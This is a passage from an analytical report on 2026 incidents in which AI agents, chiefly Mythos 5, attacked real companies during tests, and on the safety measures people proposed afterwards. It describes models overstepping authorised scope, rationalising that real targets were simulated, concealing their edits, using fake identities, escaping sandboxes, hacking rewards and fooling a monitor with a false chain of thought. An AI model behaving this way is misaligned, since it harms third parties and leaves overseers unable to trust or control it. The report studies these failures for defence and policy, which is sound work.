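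Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed the internet was a simulation, which would be an honest mistake, though perhaps a careless one. Or it may have suspected the internet was real and carried on anyway, which would be reckless, and sealing the sandbox would not remove that tendency. The second assessment tried to find out which explanation was closer to the truth.

### Working out what Mythos 5 believed

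Anthropic first examined Mythos 5's chain of thought. In 72% of cases, the model described what its tools returned as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address whether the output was simulated. It clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. A chain of thought can leave out things that influenced the model, so this evidence alone could not show whether the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation.

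To check whether the model could read the evidence correctly, the researchers showed each tool output, without the preceding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. This suggests that the original model was able to recognize a real system but was misled by its context. The comparison probably overstates the bias, though, because only the original model had been told that it had no internet access, which gave it good reason to discount realistic outputs.

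Anthropic traced how the belief developed by cutting the record off at many points and asking Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged this possibility up to 88% of the time. The rate had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. After the software condensed the record into a summary, the rate rose back to about 40%. Evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout, so the answers must have depended on something other than that evidence.

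Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27% of the time, compared with 13% when asked normally). When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back 56% of the time to saying it was certain that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% after the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway. The wording of a question affected the answers, so the exact percentages are less informative than the contradictions.

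Resampling can test why a model acted without relying on the model's own account. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, after editing the preceding output to include signs of the real internet, such as genuine certificate details. If belief in a simulation was driving the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, about as often as without the edit.

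Anthropic then added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. After reading this, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its beliefs therefore affected its behaviour, but it seems to have needed near certainty before it would stop, whereas a careful person would have stopped on a reasonable suspicion.

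A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns had followed it. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun.

The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with two tools. One describes the activity in sentences, and the other measures how strongly it resembles the activity associated with particular words. Of 234 actions for which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 (19%) came with an internal signal that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express, because the first tool sometimes makes things up.

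Together, the results make a wholly honest mistake unlikely. They don't establish that Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### What made each model stop

Anthropic also resampled the research model and Opus 4.7. The three models responded to different things.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
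|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It admitted the possibility more often but acted about as often |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the host was real | It never used the original upload route |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | It engaged the company's system in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner on the company's system forbidding access | It engaged the system in 23% of runs, almost always only to read data |
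| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the user forbidding access | It stopped in every run |
| Research model | Made the company look fictional | It stopped in none of the runs, compared with 5.5% before |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | It stopped in every run |
| Research model | Allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty | It gave up in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was down |

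Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real and said so 89% of the time when asked. But 75% of the time it also said that it had permission, which it had inferred from the shared name and the fact that it could reach the site. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, it always admitted that its actions were not allowed. Yet when they replayed the key moments without asking, it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of runs. The model was reckless because it didn't think to check a rule that it knew when prompted, and a deployer can often correct this kind of recklessness with one clear instruction.

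The research model looks worse in the reruns than in the original record, where Anthropic had taken the model's decision to stop as a tentative sign in July that more advanced models behave more appropriately. When the researchers replayed that decision, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

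The research model was also biased, though less so than Mythos 5. While deciding whether the internet was real, it classed 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, whereas a separate copy classed 66% that way. When Anthropic replaced this evidence with unmistakable signs that the targets were real, the model never attacked them, but it always looked for others that might be simulated. Allowing the model to give up addressed the problem more directly. This might also have helped with the early version of Opus 4.6, which had tried eight times to end its task. Anthropic has examined that incident in less depth, but found that the model never questioned in its reasoning whether it was authorised to attack.

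### Newer models in similar situations

To find out how common such behaviour is, Anthropic ran simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Another AI system simulated the environment and tried to draw out misbehaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs, and Claude Mythos 5.1, also newer, in 33%.

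The models did not improve steadily from one to the next in these figures, and Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older than Mythos 5, took severely harmful action in 21% and 22% of runs, less often than the two newest models.

The models took such action only when they concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, and in these tests they were right. Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the computer systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors. A model that behaves badly only in simulations might be harmless in practice if it could always tell simulations from reality, but the real incidents show that Mythos 5 could not.

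Anthropic thinks this kind of misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, but another of its simulations gives some reason for doubt. In that simulation, models worked on ordinary programming and data tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Such tasks may be rare in real work, but some models evidently act recklessly outside hacking exercises too.

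Newer models also generally did better when Anthropic placed them at critical moments in the original incidents, but their ranking depended on the moment, much as rankings in *PropensityBench* depended on pressure. Opus 5 always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to the upload. But it almost never held back at the point where the research model had begun to attack its neighbours, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time.

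### Where the recklessness may have come from

Anthropic found no single cause, but it now calls one decision about training Mythos 5 a mistake. It had trained two versions of the model, only one of which practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible. That version earned a reward only if it accepted failure and did not try to get round the obstacle. Anthropic worried that this practice made the model lazy. Employees found the other version much more usable, and the company chose the one trained without these tasks.

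A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and finished its training with more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), this copy's median score for biased reasoning was 2, compared with 4 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic had chosen. The test used only 12 scenarios, and another model did the grading.

Anthropic also suspects that models learn to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. In one training task, Mythos 5 noted that paying with a colleague's credit card might be financial misuse, then went ahead because it correctly believed it was in a sandbox. A model that learns to reason this way in training may do the same on real systems.

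### What the incidents mean for each side

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. This counts against the view that an agent must have its own goal before it becomes dangerous. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had an aim nobody had given them, Anthropic's models were looking for the flag as instructed. They went wrong in the methods they used to get it and in how easily they concluded that those methods were acceptable.

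The incidents fit the broader version of the argument from goals, which covers everything an agent will and won't do in pursuit of its aims. But this version is much less alarming than the original, in which the agent keeps searching for a way past its safeguards. Opus 4.7 stopped when instructed to in a note, and the research model gave up when it had permission.

The deployment side can cite Anthropic's belief that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is very likely true, because a model without internet access can't attack a company online unless it escapes its sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic also tested the filters in its released products and found that they would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth.

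One safeguard, however, would have failed because of the model's own reasoning. Anthropic has a monitor that reads records of agents' work afterwards and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's chain of thought said everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which wrote down what they were doing, Mythos 5 wrote a false account that it may have believed.

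The incidents are hard to count as evidence for either side. The open connection was necessary for the harm, but it doesn't explain why different models behaved so differently at the same point in the same record. Better reasoning would have made the models safer and the monitor more reliable, but nobody could have depended on it, because Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed how bad the reasoning could be.

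### The UK institute's test with deliberate internet access

One excuse for the behaviour of Anthropic's models doesn't apply to a test by AISI. The institute's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters and hadn't told the agents to leave real people and organisations alone.

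The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. The choice of model seems to have made a large difference, though these numbers are small.

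In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Anthropic had seen neither concealment nor collaboration in its own four incidents, so their absence there can't be assumed to be a fixed feature of the model.

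The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it, and the institute found no real-world harm. Nobody was watching the exercise as it ran, and the institute noticed the attack only because its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute also admitted that in some runs a faulty prompt had made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. This may have encouraged agents to break the rules, but it can't fully explain their behaviour, because some misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

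*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, examined Mythos 5's motive for the attack. The researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

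This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the upload to PyPI. But Anthropic intervened before Mythos 5 had committed to a course of action, and put its statement in the latest output. AISI intervened later and put its corrections in a summary. The momentum that Anthropic observed could explain the difference.

Järviniemi and colleagues also argue that Mythos 5's reasoning was probably motivated by completing its task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer might well use such an assistant. It gave more of these invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Random errors would also have pointed in both directions, but every invalid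 reason favoured the conclusion that allowed the model to carry on. The researchers had no information about how Anthropic trained the model, which makes their explanation hard to check.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and measured how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5's rate was 1%, far below the 31% that Anthropic had recorded for its severely harmful actions. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so neither figure is a good estimate of what Opus 5 would do in real use.

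The models' reasons for not attacking may be more informative than their attack rates. When Opus 5 didn't attack, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as a test to prove it was human when it tried to open an account. So did Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack. A low attack rate can therefore depend on obstacles that a more capable model would overcome.

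The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is also open to doubt. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. They may behave better because they are better aligned, or because they recognise when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra's results may instead overstate how readily it would attack in a real exercise, since it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

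AISI deployed the model in this incident and Anthropic developed it, but neither put all the blame on the other. AISI (2026) says that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Anthropic says that Claude should behave appropriately when other protections fail.

### Outside review, and the cases at Meta and Google

Anthropic's September assessment was less favorable to its models than the July one, which is some reason to trust it. The company also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis. But it was judging its own product. Although AISI investigated separately, it worked closely with Anthropic and examined a different incident.

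Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The agreement initially covers eight weeks and can be extended. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on the access in October. These terms are much broader than those of METR's six-day visit to OpenAI. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for a review of the UK incident.

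On October 20, METR published a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It relied only on Anthropic's report, and the terms of the review let Anthropic veto publication. METR (2026) also reported that an initial check of its own tests found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during them.

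Meta and Google have confirmed that their models, too, entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). With four developers involved, neither one company's training nor Irregular's misconfigured environments can explain every case. But the companies may well share the underlying problems of training models to persist at hard tasks and then testing them with a route to the internet.

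## Where each view would put safety effort

Developers already work on both models' goals and the safeguards around them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI organised its plan around security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes training a model not to pursue misaligned goals and, in case that fails, limiting its access and monitoring it like an employee the company can't trust. People who disagree about what causes catastrophes can accept the same list of measures and still disagree about which should get additional funding.

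Different people control each measure, so the best place to intervene in theory may be out of reach for whoever is asking.

| Point of intervention | Who can act | Who gives it most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | The developer | Those who think goals decide |
| Alignment tests before release | The developer, and outsiders with access to the model | Those who think goals decide |
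| The decision to deploy | The developer for a release, each deployer for its own uses | Both |
| Permissions and isolation | Whoever runs the agent | Those who think deployment decides |
| Monitoring | Whoever runs the agent, and the developer if it hosts the model | Mostly those who think deployment decides |
| Shutdown and recovery | Whoever runs the agent, the people it harms, and governments | Those who think deployment decides |

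### Training data and rewards

People who stress goals would start with training, because a fault introduced there stays with the model wherever it is deployed. Anthropic reported on August 31, 2026 that defective training tasks, which a model can cheat on or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 of its own tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went as far.

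The experiment shows that bad rewards can produce a dangerous disposition. But the researchers chose only tasks that models could cheat on, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few such tasks would do among thousands of sound ones.

Keeping flawed tasks out of training is difficult. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. By spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks, and reinstated those only after someone had fixed them. Some flawed tasks still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

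OpenAI is adding more examples of safe behaviour to the earliest stage of training and setting thresholds for intervening when misalignment appears during a run. Its customers can't do either. A power company that rents a model can't inspect the tasks it was trained on, so the company needs protection that works even if the developer got those tasks wrong.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

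Developers may be able to repair some bad dispositions cheaply. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score.

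For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

Share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that was honest 60% of the time and is now honest 90% of the time has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by working only on the easiest one. A separate check rejected methods that made the model less capable.

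Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The conditions were uneven, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests and refine the most promising methods, and that agents search for methods at about $4 an hour.

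All ten failures already had tests that could score a repair automatically. No such test exists for whether a highly capable agent would betray its operators once it could get away with it. Agents may also exploit the tests that do exist. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which models told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly or missed the point of the task. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy changes, and researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could persuade a company that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if none of the agents doing the work was scheming.

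### Alignment tests before release

A developer needs tests to find out whether its training worked, and a deployer can use the results to decide how much access to give an agent. Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's alignment team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that projects in this area are usually important or tractable, but not both. Automated audits are easy to run, but it is unclear whether they bear on the worst outcomes. A test that could catch a model deliberately hiding its aims would be hugely important, but they consider it nearly intractable.

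As a compromise, their team has tried adding an opportunity for sabotage to real situations from deployment, so that the model has less reason to suspect a test. They expect this to catch early schemers but probably not very competent ones. That would still be valuable if clumsy schemers come first, because a developer would get a warning while its safeguards still worked.

Tests can also miss failures that involve no scheming, as Anthropic's tests did with Mythos 5. Passing such tests therefore does not show that a deployer can safely give an agent wide access.

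### The decision to deploy

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets Google justify deploying a potentially dangerous model with evidence about either the model's dispositions or the safeguards around it. The framework's lower threshold for misalignment applies to a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google can accept the risk of deploying such a model if its protective measures reduce the risk enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the dangerous propensities.

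A higher threshold applies to models that substantially accelerate AI research. For these, Google must judge that its measures have made the risk acceptable and support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that others can assess. Evidence about the model's propensities still counts but is no longer enough alone. But the measures include alignment training, so the framework doesn't require safeguards that would hold whatever the model's goals were. Google also decides whether its own safety case is good enough. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, criticises the company's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

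Developers can also release a model in stages. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco in April. Fable 5, the version it later released to everyone, routes high-risk requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. Staged release mainly limits what malicious users can do, and does less to protect against an agent that turns against a trusted partner.

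Keeping a model inside the company isn't necessarily safer, because the model may still write the company's code and help train its successors. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no plans to release a model it calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and that in August OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. The research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. Google's framework therefore also requires approval for high-risk internal uses, such as building security systems or automating AI research.

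### Permissions and isolation

Apollo's framework has practical appeal because whoever runs an agent can restrict it today without understanding its goals. OpenAI now runs high-risk code from its models in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, one for the sandbox and one for the wider cluster of computers. An agent that gets past one layer still has to get past the other. OpenAI also removed the package service that its agents had used to reach the internet, and is preventing compromised services from changing their own network limits.

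Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow these rules:

- Give the model no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
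- Confirm that each task has a legitimate solution.
- State limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts ("You do not have internet access").

The last rule addresses the false statement about internet access that helped mislead Mythos 5. Like the rule about solvable tasks, it affects what an agent tries to do as well as what it can reach.

Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests and found no model that had broken through its sandbox to reach outside resources. Models had exploited several configuration errors but had not compromised anything outside. This is mildly encouraging, but the review used automated monitors, and an earlier search had missed one of the four real intrusions.

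Isolation also weakens over time. OpenAI warns that several harmless-looking changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. It is building tools that use its models to attack its research systems regularly. Those tools should find many gaps before an agent does, but they can't show that none remain. An agent that needs the internet or a customer database to do its job also can't be fully isolated.

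### Monitoring

A monitor can stop an action before it happens or report it afterwards. Anthropic built one that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to cover every internal task that involves tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 actions in that time. That delay may be acceptable for an agent editing a draft, but not for one operating circuit breakers.

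An agent's reasoning is worth reading as well as its actions. Shah and Farquhar say that if a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, the relevant information has to appear in the chain of thought. They accept that a chain of thought often leaves out what influenced the model, but say this mostly happens on easy tasks, which the model could do without writing anything down. The most worrying plans probably require written reasoning, and Shah and Farquhar's team found that models struggled to evade monitors when they needed to reason in writing.

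The argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the information, and it would fail for future models that do more of their reasoning internally. Training can also weaken it. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, which may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. A developer's training mistake could therefore disable a deployer's monitor.

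Monitors often fail because nobody has connected them. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous actions in the work it covers, but covers only 90% of an agent's work, it catches about 89% overall. Raising the 99% catch rate to 99.9% would bring the total to about 90%, while extending coverage to 99% would bring it to 98%. Gaps in coverage matter even more if the agent can tell which work isn't monitored.

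### Shutdown and recovery

In June, OpenAI's staff received a correct alert and let the tests continue. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, and tools to stop every run of a particular agent or task at once. Such tools might have helped in July, when the company took until the 29th to find the last version of the responsible model.

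Half an hour is short compared with the 13 hours agents took to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access. But the rule depends on tired people being willing to interrupt expensive work, often for a false alarm. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about training tasks even though they had far less reason to hurry.

Stopping an agent is harder once it has left the developer's systems. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreed warning signs of a loss of control and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They consider ordinary cybersecurity tools essential but possibly insufficient, because containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend that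 developers set and practise rules for escalating an alarm, and that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and track large computing resources.

Coordination was also a problem in July, when OpenAI took a week to recognise the agents as its own after Hugging Face had shut them out. A contact point at each developer, where victims could ask whether an attack matched one of its tests, might have shortened the delay with little effort.

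Recovery doesn't require anyone to identify the cause. If the power company's engineers can disconnect the agent and operate the substations by hand, they can shorten a blackout caused by a scheming agent, a confused one or a storm. A company that can't decide which side of the dispute is right therefore has good reason to invest in recovery. Recovery offers little protection against harm that people can't reverse, such as deaths, or against an agent that has also disabled the manual controls.

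### How risk reports combine the arguments

Some developers now publish reports on whether their whole set of measures is adequate. Anthropic made separate claims about its models' dispositions, limited abilities and safeguards in a February 2026 risk report. An August report developed these into a formal model, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. For each kind of misalignment:

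Expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

For example, if an agent has a 2% chance of having a disposition that would cause $100 billion in damage, and safeguards would prevent 90% of that damage, the expected loss is $200 million. Anthropic rates these factors in words, such as "low" and "very low".

One argument for safeguards is that an agent would need to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe, so Anthropic's monitoring would catch at least one attempt and the company would then fix the problem. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one in 30 is about 96%. An agent that acts only when it is confident nobody is watching would be much more likely to go unnoticed.

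The whole case relies heavily on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being caught. If they had this ability, Anthropic couldn't treat the absence of observed scheming as good evidence of good dispositions, and its monitoring would be less reliable. Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail in that case. The three arguments could therefore fail together, so multiplying their chances of failure as if they were independent would give a far too optimistic estimate.

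Zvi praises the company for disclosing so much but disputes other parts of the case. The report considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or running undetected inside a company. He doubts that ruling these out is much evidence about routes nobody foresaw. The report also concentrates on intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes, but he thinks most of the damage in OpenAI's incident was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do. People who stress deployment have particular reason to object to this exclusion, because accidents are a large part of their concern.

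The argument that a model is incapable of catastrophic harm also gets weaker as models improve. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in capability. The case for safety then has to rely more on arguments about dispositions and safeguards.

Recent incidents have already cast some doubt on the judgment about dispositions. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but didn't think this significantly raised the risk of very harmful actions. In the incidents it disclosed from July onwards, other Claude models broke into real systems because of a similar willingness. None of these incidents was catastrophic, so the April judgment may still be right. But Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of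 catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

### A narrow job, a laboratory and a download

Suppose the power company uses a weak agent only to summarise maintenance logs and draft work orders. The agent can't operate breakers or send anything without an engineer's approval. It lacks the skill to break out of its software, and its most likely failure is to omit a fault from a summary. The company should spend its money on narrow permissions, checks against the original logs and a way to work without the agent. Better alignment training would barely reduce the risk, because harmful aims cause hardly any of it. Those aims would matter more if the company later installed a much more capable model with the same permissions, so it should reassess the permissions with every upgrade.

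A highly capable agent inside an AI laboratory is close to the opposite case. It may need broad access to be useful, and can work on its successors' training data or the code that monitors it. It may also find unknown flaws in its sandbox. Permission settings can't make an agent try harder, and some harm would be hard to recognise even afterwards. Zvi thinks Anthropic would probably catch a model that consciously held back on safety research, but not one that did mediocre work because it lacked motivation.

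Good dispositions matter most in the laboratory, where the argument from search is strongest. But a mistaken judgment about dispositions could also do the most damage there, so the company should keep some safeguards that the agent can't modify and have people or independent systems review changes to training and monitoring. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by automatically reviewing changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect.

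When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download and run it. The developer can't monitor these copies, limit their permissions or recall them. *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, separates measures within the model from measures in the system around it. It notes that businesses building on a model can adopt some of the system measures, such as filters and user monitoring. Malicious businesses won't adopt them, however, and careless ones may not either.

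The developer's effort therefore has to go into the model itself and the decision whether to publish it. Alignment training will protect ordinary users from many accidents, although someone who wants a harmful agent can often undo it with a little further training. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data is harder to reverse. The developer should also test the model after trying to remove its protections, since some users will try to remove them too. Beyond these measures, society has to rely on defences at the places an agent might attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for misuse.

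Google's framework allows a developer to weigh the benefits of publishing a model's weights against the risks. When judging misuse, the developer also considers what is already available, since releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable public one has few protections. This reasoning is sensible for one release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

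### Slowing down when neither kind of measure is ready

Suppose a developer expects to build a much more capable agent in eight months, but needs twelve to develop training and safeguards it can trust. Delaying the agent by four months would give the developer enough time. Someone who thinks an agent's own goals determine whether it causes catastrophic harm could support the delay to allow more alignment research, while someone who thinks deployers' safeguards determine this could support it to allow more work on isolation and emergency planning.

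*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that human researchers are too few and too slow to solve alignment if it needs a great deal of work quickly. Developers would then have to hold back capabilities substantially or get AI systems to do the research, and using AI systems may not work. The speaker thinks alignment may turn out to need little work, but doesn't want to count on that.

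Anthropic distinguishes slowing down within one company from slowing down across the industry, and it has slowed some of its own work. It froze its training tasks in the spring. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. After the July incidents, it paused its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks. A leading developer can evidently tolerate delays of this length, though Anthropic decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It also says the world would benefit from having, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

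The most common objection to one company slowing down alone is that a rival will move ahead. If the rival is two months behind, a four-month pause gives it a two-month lead, and its safeguards may be worse. An analyst quoted by Axios argued that if other companies slowed down and Anthropic didn't pause its internal work, Anthropic would probably be the first to reach artificial general intelligence. Delaying a public release doesn't solve this problem, because a company can keep using the model to build the next one. Coordination would solve it, but only if companies could check on one another's internal work, and the public knows about Model 2 only because Anthropic disclosed it.

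Another objection to a pause is that safety researchers need capable models to study and to help with their research. Shah and Farquhar think current models are similar enough to the ones that will greatly accelerate AI research that progress in aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over. If so, researchers have plenty to do during a pause. But the agents that reduced the ten alignment failures ran on a recent model, and researchers wouldn't have had them if development had paused several years ago. This is more an argument about when to pause than whether to. Developers could also stop training more capable models while continuing to use existing ones for research.

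Defining "ready" in advance is also hard. Zvi expects developers to rewrite their thresholds if a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but thinks companies should be willing to make real sacrifices before they loosen one. Otherwise, their promises to stop at a threshold are weakest when they have the most to lose by stopping.

People who regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative would add that delay would definitely make patients and businesses wait longer for useful systems. They might prefer to slow deployment, letting developers build more capable agents while power companies and hospitals give them access only gradually. This would preserve some of the benefits and give deployers time to learn from small failures. It works much less well inside an AI company where agents are helping to build their successors, because restricting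 what those agents may do also slows development.

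## What the law asks of developers and deployers

After an agent causes harm, a court may have to decide who pays, and companies can use either explanation of the cause to try to avoid liability. In the staged blackout, the power company could argue that the agent acted on its own goals, while the developer could argue that the power company set the agent's permissions wrongly. If a court accepted both arguments, the people who lost their heating would receive no compensation from either company.

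### Two ways to sue over the blackout

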